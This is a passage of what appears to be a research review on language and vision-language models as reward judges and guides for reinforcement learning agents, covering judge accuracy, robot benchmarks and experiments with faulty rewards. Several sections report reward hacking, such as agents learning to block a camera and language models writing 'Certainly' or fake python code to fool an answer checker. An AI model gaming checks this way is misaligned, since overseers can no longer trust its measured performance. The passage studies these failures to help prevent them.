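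The first remedy was to ask the model about each pair twice, swapping the order of the clips, and to discard the pair unless both answers favoured the same clip. This raised accuracy to 64.8%. It removes choices that depend on which clip comes first, but not mistakes that the model makes in both orders. Lin's method of repeated rankings has the same limitation.

For the second remedy, GPT-4o mini wrote an imagined clip that starts where the better real clip starts but gets closer to the goal. The program labeled the imagined clip as preferable to the real one and trained the reward model on that pair too. The imagined movement doesn't have to be physically possible, because the arm never tries to copy it directly. With both remedies, accuracy on real clips reached 72.3%, and 37% of the pairs were discarded.

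GPT-4o mini had not changed between these measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute the last increase to the agent's progress, because a better reward model produced a better policy, whose more varied clips were easier to tell apart. The accuracy of model feedback therefore depends on the agent being judged, and it can be lowest at the start of training, when the agent most needs help.

### Three sources of ungrounded output

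A model can give a wrong score because it misreads the state, lacks information about the task's rules, or reasons incorrectly about a state it has read correctly, and each cause requires a different fix.

Lee and colleagues give a clear case of a model misreading videos. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored a robot's attempt to open a drawer 5 out of 5, although the robot failed to grasp the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers prompted the model to describe the video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. In another video the robot opened the drawer, but the model scored the attempt 2 out of 5, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The descriptions closely fit the scores, but they came from a separate request, so they don't prove what caused the scores. A better camera angle or more frames might reduce such errors.

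Even a model that sees perfectly can misjudge success if the prompt omits a rule, and the fix is to state that rule. In Tu and colleagues' button task, the arm succeeds only if it keeps the button pressed until the episode ends, but the prompt states only that the goal is to press a button. A model could correctly see the arm press the button and let it spring back, and still count this as success. Tu and colleagues don't report such a case, but Liang and colleagues observed something similar with Robometer. On a coffee-making task, its progress estimate stalled or fell when the instruction was brief, and rose steadily when the instruction spelled out the steps.

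Tu and colleagues' experiment also offers the best evidence of faulty reasoning. GPT-4o mini received exact coordinates, so it had no image to misread. Some of its wrong choices may only reflect a different judgment about which of two poor clips is better. But on a drawer-opening task, the larger GPT-4o was more accurate, at about 20 times the price, which suggests that at least some of the errors came from how the smaller model interpreted the coordinates.

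### Newer robot benchmarks

By late 2026, the best models scored close to the maximum on the older progress tests. *FLORA* (2026) reports value-order correlations of 98.9% and 99.6% for its reward model on Robometer's benchmark, and another model matched the first figure. The paper also notes that public benchmarks don't test whether a model can find the moment when a robot goes wrong.

Other groups have focused on that weakness. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes attempts in which the robot nearly finishes, then drops the object or stalls. On 400 real-robot recordings, progress scores often stayed high after such failures. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) introduces LOOM, a benchmark of 300 long recordings in which robots hesitate, lose progress and recover. It includes human-calibrated progress values for 19,618 frames. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026)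 compares Robometer, RoboReward and a third model on a shared set of recordings, including one in which the robot should be placing soap but handles the wrong object.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) goes furthest in examining why a score is high. Its benchmark has 1,117 videos of trained robot policies, with failures that arose naturally instead of through editing. In one example, a robot sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain. A score that tracks movement, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos would still rise. The benchmark also shows some attempts from two views, only one of which contains enough evidence to judge the result. A model that is equally confident with both views is probably not relying on the evidence.

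### Errors that a fixed test can't rank

Mistakes of the same size count equally toward a model's average error, but they can affect a learning agent differently. Suppose a test has 60 failures with a true score of 2 and 40 successes with a true score of 5. One model scores everything a point too low, so its average error is 1.0, but it still scores every success three points above every failure. Another model gives 20 of the failures a 5 and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is only 0.6, but it gives a third of the failures the same reward as a success.

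The share of a judge's acceptances that are correct also depends on how often the robot succeeds. If a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, nine in ten of its acceptances are correct on a test with equal numbers of each. But if a robot succeeds 5% of the time, as Lee and colleagues' arm did at first with the toy monkey, the same judge would reward 45 successes and 95 failures in 1,000 attempts. Most of the rewards would be false even before the robot had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

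Training then changes the mix of mistakes again, because the agent keeps returning to situations where a mistake earns it reward, such as the wrongly rewarded corner in the key room. Other mistakes may be common in the test but harmless in practice because the agent never reaches the situations where they occur. Which mistakes matter depends on what the agent can reach, how easily it gets there and what else earns reward. To find out, researchers have to let an agent train against the scores, as *CriticHack* (2026) does with RoboReward and Robometer.

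## Training with and without model feedback

An agent trained with model feedback may learn faster than one trained without it, needing less experience to reach a given success rate, or it may perform better when training ends. These two effects are easy to confuse because training usually ends when the budget runs out, even if the agent is still improving.

A short training run can make faster learning look like better final performance. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann tested an agent on a simple BabyAI task, walking to the only object in a room. With hints from a language model, the agent reached a 75% success rate after 180,000 frames, or steps of play. Without hints, it needed 1.58 million. By the end of training at 3 million frames, both versions succeeded every time. If the researchers had stopped at 200,000 frames,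 the hints would have seemed to raise final performance by at least 25 percentage points.

### Hints as an extra input

Every five steps, Jain and Grossmann's program sent the language model Llama 3 70B a text map of the grid, the agent's last five actions and the instruction. The model suggested an action, and the program added it to the agent's observation with a flag set to 1. On the other steps, the agent received a neutral value and a flag of 0. The method required no changes to PPO.

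The researchers checked 30 hints by hand, and 73% matched the best action. The model had read the map correctly in 76% of cases, and when it had, its suggestion followed logically 84% of the time. Because the sample was so small, the true share of hints that match the best action could plausibly be from about 55% to 86%.

They also trained an agent on perfect hints from a planner. The table shows success rates at the end of training.

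| Task | No hints | Model hints every 10 steps | Model hints every 5 steps | Perfect hints every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a particular door | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object, given its location | 17.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The paper's headline ninefold gain in learning speed is from the easiest task, where final performance was the same with or without the language model's hints. Its other headline figure, a 71% relative gain in success, is from the hardest task. On the door task, the model's hints made learning only 1.2 times faster and hardly changed the final result, although perfect hints helped a great deal.

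The gain on the hardest task is also less secure than it looks. It nearly vanished when the hints came every ten steps. The agent also did worse when it received the text of the instruction as well as the hints, with a success rate of 20.4%. Jain and Grossmann don't report repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

The standard agent apparently did not receive the instruction as text, while the language model did, so a hint could help partly by revealing which object to pick up. An agent given the text without hints scored 15.9%, no better than the standard agent, but it may not have learned to read the text.

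Even perfect hints about subgoals did not help. The published test used the easiest task, where a subgoal such as "go next to the object" adds little information beyond the task itself.

Because of the flag, the agent gets some practice at acting without hints, but never for more than four steps in a row. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests it with the hints permanently switched off. The success rates don't show whether the agent learned the task or learned to follow the last hint until the next one arrives.

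### A model that shares the controls

When the model helps choose the actions during the measurement, a high success rate may reveal very little about the agent. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, report 99.9% success on a MiniGrid key-and-door task, against 5.9% for PPO without guidance. They first trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on a planner's best moves. At each step the program ran BERT eight times with random parts of the network switched off, averaged the results, and measured how uncertain the average was. It then chose an action from the mixture

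P = (1 − H)·P_model + H·P_agent

where H is the uncertainty, scaled from 0 to 1. If BERT is certain, H is 0 and the agent's own policy has no influence.

The 99.9% success rate covers all 1,000 training episodes. PPO updated the agent once every 50 episodes, so the mixture must have succeeded at least 49 times before the agent had learned anything. BERT already matched the planner's choice in 99.17% of states, and the key, door and goal were always in the same places. The result therefore shows that BERT can reproduce the planner's route, but what the agent could do alone is unknown.

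### Guidance for a few thousand steps

In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) confined the language models' help to a short period of training. One model reviews the agent's latest attempt and decides whether to intervene. Another writes a short program that adds a correction to each of the agent's actions. The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), which can use stored steps regardless of who chose the actions, so it also learns from the corrected actions.

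In the MountainCar task, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. It earns a reward at the top but receives a penalty for accelerating. An agent trained with plain SAC learned to stand still, which avoids the penalty. Ma and colleagues' agent received guidance from step 50,000 to step 53,000, began reaching the top almost at once, and kept doing so after the guidance ended.

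This is good evidence that the model's feedback improved final performance in a way that doesn't depend on keeping the model. The plain agent had settled into a habit that never took it to the goal, so more training of the same kind might not have helped. But the agent may not have needed a language model, since another version, which earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, found the solution after about 80,000 steps.

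In MountainCar, earlier guidance worked better, and a moderate duration worked best. Corrected steps were too small a share of the stored steps when guidance was too brief, and guidance that went on too long kept the agent from finding better solutions. This fits the method's convergence proof, which assumes that the guided policy is at least as good as the agent's own in every state. That assumption no longer holds once the agent outperforms its guide.

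Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot with 17 joints to walk. The guided agent started more slowly than plain SAC but finished with a higher reward. They attribute the slow start to the robot's difficulty in balancing even with guidance. However, their training curves place the guidance between steps 700,000 and 800,000. The two agents should have trained in the same way before then, so the early gap may be due to chance.

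### A small student of a large model

LaGO, a method by Liu, Huang and Wu (2026), in *LaGO*, guides the agent throughout training, but the finished agent acts without the language model. Liu and colleagues began with recorded expert demonstrations. They trained small extra layers that convert the numbers describing a state into a form the language model can process, and another layer that turns its output into a prediction of the expert's next action. PPO then trained a separate policy on the task, with an added penalty for disagreeing with the prediction. When the actions are discrete, the penalty is

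−β · log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent gives to the model's action and β sets the strength of the guidance. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the agent gives that action a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gives it 5%.

LaGO raised the average success rate from 15.1% to 27.2% on CLEVR-Robot, where the agent arranges five balls, and from 2.7% to 15.2% on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The gains on CLEVR-Robot varied by task type. Success rose from 23.0% to 41.3% on tasks that the demonstrations covered, from 13.8% to 14.8% on the easier new tasks, and from 0.7% to 14.0% on the harder new tasks.

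Plain PPO received no demonstrations, so some of LaGO's gain may come from the expert data and not from the language model's general knowledge. A small network trained on the same demonstrations would have been a fairer comparison. On Meta-World, Liu and colleagues found that LaGO did much worse with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) than with Llama 2 (7 billion), and in some cases worse than PPO without guidance. Both models learned from demonstrations, so expert data alone can't account for the results with Llama 2.

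The fine-tuned language model, acting directly, outperformed both plain PPO and the agent it had guided. The guided agent's advantage is its size. It has about 57,000 parameters, making it over 100,000 times smaller than Llama 2 7B, and it can run on its own. But β stays constant, so the penalty would keep pulling the agent towards the model's choices even if the agent had found something better. Liu and colleagues suggest reducing β over time as future work.

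### How scores made a driving policy cautious

Feedback can also change what an agent learns to do. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to drive in a highway simulator. Each agent received its own speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes, and could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. In the hybrid version, a language model scored each action from 0 to 10 during training, and the program combined this score with the environment reward. The agents were tested without the language model.

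The researchers used two small models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, and also had each one drive by itself. The table shows results from 100 test episodes on the standard highway. The drivers that learned were each trained for 50,000 steps.

| Driver | Episodes without a collision | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89% | 26.8 |
| Gemma3 alone | 91% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 alone | 87% | 22.3 |
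| Hybrid, Gemma3 scores added | 95% | 22.3 |
| Hybrid, Gemma3 scores averaged | 99% | 22.6 |
| Hybrid, Gemma3 scores centred | 97% | 22.2 |
| Hybrid, Qwen3 scores added | 91% | 23.2 |
| Hybrid, Qwen3 scores averaged | 57% | 27.8 |
| Hybrid, Qwen3 scores centred | 80% | 27.0 |

Across all three road types, reinforcement learning alone avoided collisions in 73% to 89% of episodes after 50,000 steps, and the best result for a language model alone was 94%. The hybrids' success rates ranged from 46% to 100%. Anvar and colleagues describe the hybrids as falling between the two approaches used alone, which is true of many of the speeds but not of all the success rates.

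Agents trained with Gemma3's scores drove more slowly than agents trained with reinforcement learning alone on every road, at both training lengths and with all three ways of combining the rewards. The prompt specified a speed of about 30 metres per second when safe, but it gave the model only the action, the car's speed and the time to collision in the current lane. Slowing down usually increases that time, so it tends to look like a good decision. The model also had no information about whether the next lane was free.

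The agent stayed cautious after the model was removed because it had learned its value estimates from the combined reward. Suppose that driving fast receives 0.9 from the environment and a model score of 0.6, while driving slowly receives 0.7 and a score of 0.9. Driving fast has the higher environment reward, but the totals are 1.5 and 1.6, so the agent learns to drive slowly. Potential-based shaping would have prevented the scores from changing which policy is best. Anvar and colleagues instead added the score itself to the reward at every step and never reduced its weight.

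Driving slowly was also safer in the simulator than it would be on a real road. Anvar and colleagues point out that faster cars pulled ahead, leaving the slow car with less traffic to hit. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, the agent without a language model also became safer and slower. Its success rate on the standard highway rose from 63% to 89%, while its mean speed fell from 28.3 to 26.8 metres per second. Gemma3's scores led the agent to give up more speed for a higher success rate, which does not necessarily make it a better driver.

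The Qwen3 results are harder to interpret because two of the three ways of combining the rewards appear to be identical. Let R be the environment reward and s the model's score, both between 0 and 1. Averaging gives (R + s)/2. Centring gives R + s − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Rescaling this to the range from 0 to 1, as the paper describes, means adding 0.5 and dividing by 2:

(R + s − 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = (R + s)/2

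If the program did this, both agents trained on the same reward formula, and the difference between avoiding collisions in 57% of episodes and in 80% would come from chance in training or from inconsistent scores by Qwen3. Simply adding the rewards gives R + s, which is twice as large but has the same best policy, although the scale can affect how a network learns. The three road types don't provide independent checks, because the researchers trained every agent on only one of them.

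### Acting or supplying the reward

The fine-tuned model in LaGO was better at acting than the agent it guided. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, mostly found the opposite for models without fine-tuning. They compared a language model that chose every action with an agent that received no environment reward and learned, as in Motif, from a reward model trained on a language model's preferences.

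The researchers compared two uses of language models, choosing actions directly and providing rewards, in four settings: difficult web tasks from MiniWob, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the actions, while the smaller Llama 3 judged text and PaliGemma judged images for the reward approach. Although direct action used the stronger model and more elaborate prompts, it matched the reward approach only on the web tasks, where the actions are close to ordinary language, and did worse elsewhere.

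One likely reason is that choosing an action requires knowing what it will do. When Klissarov and colleagues asked a model to predict the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model can recognise which of two situations is closer to the goal without being able to predict how to get there.

Unlike GPT-4o, the agent that learned from preferences also had the benefit of training. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to act. With expert demonstrations and a million samples, it succeeded 87% of the time, against 72% for the agent that learned from preferences, but it needed about 350 times as much computation. A model trained to act by reinforcement learning alone reached only 9%. Having a language model act directly can therefore work better when expert data and computing power are plentiful, which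 is consistent with the LaGO results.

On *Door Key*, the learned reward mainly helped the agent learn faster. The reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, and the agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps it needed with the sparse reward. Nourzad and Joe-Wong also report faster early learning from their stored subgoals, with final returns comparable to those of methods that query the model often.

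Across the four settings, agents trained on the learned reward performed about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards, averaging 89.9 against 86.3 on a normalised scale. The learned reward's average includes Meta-World results obtained after the researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma. Before fine-tuning, the agent succeeded only 15% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, and fine-tuning on about 100 captioned images improved this substantially. In other robot experiments, reported in *Large Reward Models* (2026), model-generated rewards improved a robot policy, but the policy still performed worse than one trained on the true reward.

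Knowledge of the usual rules can also mislead a model that gives feedback. In a version of Wordle that changed what the colours mean, Llama 3's preferences matched the best strategy poorly until the prompt explained the change.

Experiments in NetHack showed that a reward model can go out of date. Motif added a bonus for rare observations to encourage exploration. Klissarov and colleagues replaced the bonus with a prompt that discouraged repetition. This worked when the reward model could take earlier observations into account and the language model kept judging new clips as the agent learned. When they collected all the preferences in advance and scored each observation separately, performance collapsed. The finished agent didn't need the language model, but successful training depended on continued access to it.

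### Would more training have closed the gap?

More training would probably not have helped the plain agent in MountainCar, since it had learned to avoid the very actions that lead to the goal. Whether it would have helped on the hardest BabyAI task is less clear. Jain and Grossmann trained for 5 million frames, whereas Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' agent needed at least 2.2 million episodes to learn the object-placing task. Even at 12 steps per episode, that is more than 26 million frames. The tasks differ, but an agent with a 17.2% success rate after 5 million frames may still have been improving. The same is true of plain PPO in the LaGO experiments. To show that feedback raised the limit of what these agents can learn, researchers would have to train the unaided versions until they stopped improving.

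They would also need more runs. Klissarov and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, but Bhatta and colleagues used one random seed, and Anvar and colleagues used one for reinforcement learning alone. Liu and colleagues report the spread over the last ten steps of training, not across separate runs. The 23-point gap between the two Qwen3 drivers is almost twice the gain of about 12 points from LaGO or from hints on the hardest BabyAI task. Chance may matter less in those tasks, but single runs can't establish that.

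Most of these experiments used simple simulators and language models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models would probably give better hints, and LaGO's results suggest that agents would benefit from them.

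## Experiments on wrong and noisy feedback

To measure how much damage wrong feedback does, researchers add errors on purpose, or start with a perfect source of reward and corrupt it in one specific way. Comparing agents trained with and without model feedback doesn't isolate this damage, because the agent receives wrong and correct feedback mixed together. The error rate matters less than whether the agent can learn to cause the errors.

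### Why random errors can average out

Suppose a judge pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, but wrongly rewards a share f of the failures and misses a share m of the successes. On average a success then earns 1 − m and a failure earns f, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − f − m

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language models trained on problems with checkable answers, uses J to describe how much of the learning signal remains. If f and m are both 0.2, J is 0.6, and success still brings more reward than failure. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the training process and finds that errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero.

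In the earlier example of a robot that succeeds 5% of the time, the judge accepted 90% of successes and 10% of failures, so most of the rewards were false, but J was still 0.8. If the false rewards fall at random, every kind of failure earns 0.1 on average and success earns 0.9, and a robot with enough attempts can learn the difference. But if all the false rewards go to one behaviour, such as blocking the camera, that behaviour earns 1 every time. This is more than success earns, so the robot learns to block the camera.

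*Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference with two small language models learning to add and subtract decimals. They started with an exact answer checker and gave it one fault at a time.

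| What the faulty checker does | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula notation | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
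| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The models could learn to avoid the notation that the checker rejected, and after that they received correct feedback. The checker that accepted near misses gave almost every answer the full reward by about step 50, so the models had little left to learn from.

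The two keywords had different effects because rewarding them encouraged different habits. To earn the reward for "Certainly", a model could put the word in front of a mostly correct calculation. Rewarding "python" taught it to write something that looked like program code, followed by a made-up result. An error that is rare at the start can also ruin training, because rewarding it makes the model produce it more and more often. In one comparison, a fault with a lower error rate caused a collapse, while a similar fault with a higher rate only stopped the improvement early.

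The experiment used simple sums and artificial faults, so it doesn't show how common such triggers are in practice. Estimates of how much random error is tolerable vary widely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes work in which flipping up to 15% of rewards did little damage, while Egashira and colleagues cite a figure of 40%. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that real noise is often systematic, in which case neither figure is very useful.

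Some reward model errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm to training. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Why similarity scores reward near misses

An early warning about false positives in games came from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They used CLIP and X-CLIP, an older type of vision-language model that turns an image or video and a sentence into two lists of numbers, u and v. The reward was the cosine similarity between them:

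(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" can have similar vectors because they share most of their words, even though they describe different outcomes. A single score also captures little about order or completeness. If the instruction is to tidy the room before leaving, a video of the agent leaving an untidy room may still match much of the sentence.

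Huang and colleagues tested the models by altering matching pairs of videos and instructions. They played videos backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two tasks, and removed one of the tasks. The altered pairs no longer matched, but the models still gave them high scores.

The reward rule increased the reward an agent could get from near misses. The agent received the similarity score as reward at every step until its total for the current instruction reached 2.0, and then moved on to the next one. With a near miss that scores 0.4, the agent could reach that limit in five steps without ever following the instruction.

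In a MiniGrid task that involved touching objects in a set order, adding this reward to PPO cut the agent's score from 24.9 to 12.4. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game in which the agent must fetch keys, the agent even received reward for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, a survival game, the score dropped from 16.8 to 9.4, although 98% of the matches the reward model accepted on test recordings were correct. Huang and colleagues point out that the fixed list of instructions also hindered the agent in Crafter, since it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Some of that drop would therefore probably have happened even with a perfect reward model.

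### False rewards and missed rewards

To isolate the effect of feedback errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that read the true state of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to get through three rooms, and it also received a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Instruction reward | Agents reaching the exit | Learning speed (higher is faster) |
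|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small extra reward for getting near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Reward for later steps even if earlier ones are missing | 16.7% | 0.051 |

In the last version, the agent fixated on the final instruction, to walk left to the door, without fetching the key first.

Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than missed rewards, treating the agent with no instruction reward as the extreme case of missed rewards. This holds in their set-up, but only because the novelty bonus was enough to solve the task. Without the bonus, PPO always reached the exit when given correct instruction rewards and never reached it without them. Missed rewards could do as much harm as false positives to an agent that has no other way to find the goal.

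One test removed a percentage of the correct rewards, and another added small false rewards to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage, though each was only a tenth the size of a correct one. But a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals, so the same percentage means many more errors. The paper also argues theoretically that the harm from scores that are too low has a limit, but no limit is known for scores that are too high. The argument doesn't establish how large the harm usually is.

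Even when the feedback was correct, the agent with instruction rewards and no novelty bonus had a learning speed of only 0.287. The instructions led it over a ladder and a conveyor belt, while the agent with only the novelty bonus learned to jump straight to a rope.

More recent vision-language models, which take instructions in a prompt, can cause the same problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards from such a model kept collecting more reward but never completed the task.

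### A stricter payment rule

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), makes the reward rarer. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers collect similarity scores for videos that do match their instructions, and set a threshold that at least 90% of them should pass.
2. During training, the agent gets a single reward when its behaviour passes the threshold, and moves on to the next instruction. It gets nothing for scores below the threshold.
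3. The program reduces the reward for instructions that the model detects suspiciously often.

The full formula is

reward = max(b − p, 0)

where b is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the instruction's share of all detections under the previous version of the policy. If "climb the ladder" made up 40% of detections, the next detection would pay only 0.6.

The threshold comes from correct matches alone, so it directly limits missed rewards but does not guarantee a limit on false ones. The agent still receives a reward for a near miss that scores as high as a real success.

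The table shows the results for the version that judges single frames. The scores combine the agent's success rates on the subtasks of each game.

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
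| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the MiniGrid score compared with raw similarity. A comparison with the novelty bonus alone, which needs no language model, is more informative. Adding BiMI to that bonus helped a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge* but almost not at all in MiniGrid, and in Crafter the agent did much better without any instruction reward. So in MiniGrid and Crafter, BiMI removed some or most of the feedback's harm but did not make the feedback clearly worth using.

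The third step hurt performance in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive. BiMI treated the frequent detections as a sign of error and reduced the reward for them. Using the threshold without this step gave a score of 10.7.

Later work uses similar thresholds with newer models. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model judged robot attempts successful too often. The paper therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled recordings.

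### Asking the model again

A threshold uses one answer, but asking repeatedly also shows how stable the model's judgement is. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had language models rank pairs of states in grid worlds where the agent must reach a goal, sometimes through locked doors. Its method is the earlier version of the one in Lin's thesis, which trains a scorer on the rankings and rewards the agent for changes in score. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair correctly.

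| Model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |

Agents learned all three tasks with one ranking per pair from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, but none learned either locked-door task with one ranking per pair from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B. These models are old now, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this kind of training needs.

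Training the scorer already removed some errors. Llama 3 70B ranked 89% of pairs correctly with one locked door, and the scorer trained on its answers ranked 97% correctly, presumably because correct answers about similar states outweighed mistakes about any one state. Llama 3 8B performed close to chance, and its scorer reached only 55%.

A single ranking gives the scorer no sign of uncertainty, even when it is wrong, but when repeated answers disagree, the reward shrinks towards zero. Lin and colleagues mapped this effect in the world with two locked doors. When the rankings were evenly split everywhere, the scorer gave every square the same score. Splitting them in only one area flattened the scores there, but the scores still rose along the correct route elsewhere.

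They then randomly flipped some of the correct rankings for this world. When 60% of the rankings were correct, the average return was 0 with one ranking per pair and close to the best possible with ten.

This happens because combining rankings reduces errors. A single ranking is wrong 40% of the time, but among ten independent rankings, the wrong answer wins a majority only about 17% of the time and ties another 20%. Most of the wrong majorities are also narrow. A six-to-four vote gives a score difference of only 0.41, compared with 2.2 for nine to one, so the remaining mistakes tend to have little effect.

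Lin and colleagues also asked the real Mixtral model to rank each pair five times. Agents learned faster than with one ranking per pair in all four tasks, and the gain was largest in the task with one locked door. Both versions used the same number of pairs, so the repeated rankings required five times as many answers. It isn't clear whether using the extra answers to rank new pairs would have worked just as well.

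Lin's thesis extends the test to teams. In one task, two agents must each press a different switch to open a door. When 80% of the rankings were correct, four rankings per pair raised the team's return to the best possible level. When 70% were correct, a single ranking per pair failed completely, while four produced some useful policies. The researchers had again flipped the rankings at random, and repetition handles random errors better than any other kind.

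### Mistakes the model repeats

Suppose a model ranks 100 pairs. It always gets 70 right and always gets 10 wrong, and it guesses on the other 20, so its average accuracy is 80%. If a researcher asks about each pair five times and keeps only the pairs where all five answers agree, this removes about 19 of the 20 pairs it guesses on but none of the 10 it always gets wrong. About 13% of the remaining rankings are wrong.

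If another model is also 80% accurate, but each of its answers has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the same filter leaves about one mistake per thousand remaining pairs, although it discards two-thirds of the pairs. The two models would score the same on a normal accuracy test, but asking the first one a hundred times instead of five would still leave its error rate after filtering at 12.5%.

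In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the weaker models seem to have made a repeated mistake in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling over. The prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two states, and the weaker ones seem to have rewarded speed at the expense of stability. For these models, using the raw score as the reward worked better than using the change in score. The five-answer test did not include Hopper, but repeating the question would probably not have helped if the models misread the goal every time.

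A repeated mistake in feedback isn't always serious. In another of Lin's team tasks, one agent clears rubble while the other rescues victims. A hand-written rule always ranked clearing a blocked passage first, even when the agent was next to other rubble that it would have to clear later anyway. The team still learned the task with this rule, but slightly more slowly than with GPT-4o's rankings.

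Catching repeated mistakes takes information from outside the model. CoREN, described by Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble*, combines agreement with two such sources. It trains an agent for simulated household tasks on stored recordings, so the agent can't try things out for itself. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro rates each recorded action under several different prompts, and CoREN takes three votes:

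- The first counts the ratings from all the prompts.
- The second leaves out prompts under which the model gave wrong answers to factual questions about the scene.
- The third leaves out top-rated actions if the model, when asked again, doubts that they would complete the task.

A small network then learns how much weight to give each vote, so that the total reward for a recording matches whether the attempt succeeded.

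| Source of reward | Success with detailed instructions |
|---|---|
| Task success only | 5.6% |
| Repeated answers to one prompt | 43.2% |
| First vote only (agreement between prompts) | 47.2% |
| Second vote only (with factual check) | 52.0% |
| Third vote only (with second look) | 45.6% |
| Majority of the three votes | 60.8% |
| CoREN | 66.4% |

Changing the prompt worked only slightly better than repeating it. Checking against facts and learning the weights from real outcomes both helped more. CoREN still depended heavily on the language model, and its success rate fell to 12.0% when Llama 3 8B gave the ratings.

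Real outcomes also made CoREN easier to adapt. After moving important objects, the researchers relabelled some recordings as successes or failures and retrained only the weights, without querying the language model again. CoREN reached 60.0% in this test, against 35.4% for repeated answers. The other method could not use the new labels, so the gap reflects their value as well as that of the voting.

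### What it costs to abstain

Discarding uncertain answers has a price, which Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, measured in a system that plans the recovery from cyberattacks. The system doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it faces the same choice of when to trust a model. At each step, a language model suggests three actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each. The system calculates their consistency as

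exp(−0.9 × variance of the three predictions)

and abstains if the result is 0.9 or less. Predictions of 6, 6 and 6 give a consistency of 1, while 6, 6 and 7 give 0.82, so a disagreement of a single step is enough to make the system abstain. It then gets outside feedback on the action it would have chosen, for instance by trying it in a simulated copy of the network, and the model makes new suggestions.

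The researchers chose the threshold using 100 cases in which the system would have picked a hallucinated action, meaning one that brings the recovery no closer. Keeping the chance of accepting such a case below 5% required at least 96 of the 100 to fall at or below the threshold. Most hallucinations in this domain therefore came with visible disagreement. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble those 100. It also limits the share of hallucinated actions that are accepted, which is different from the share of accepted actions that are hallucinated.

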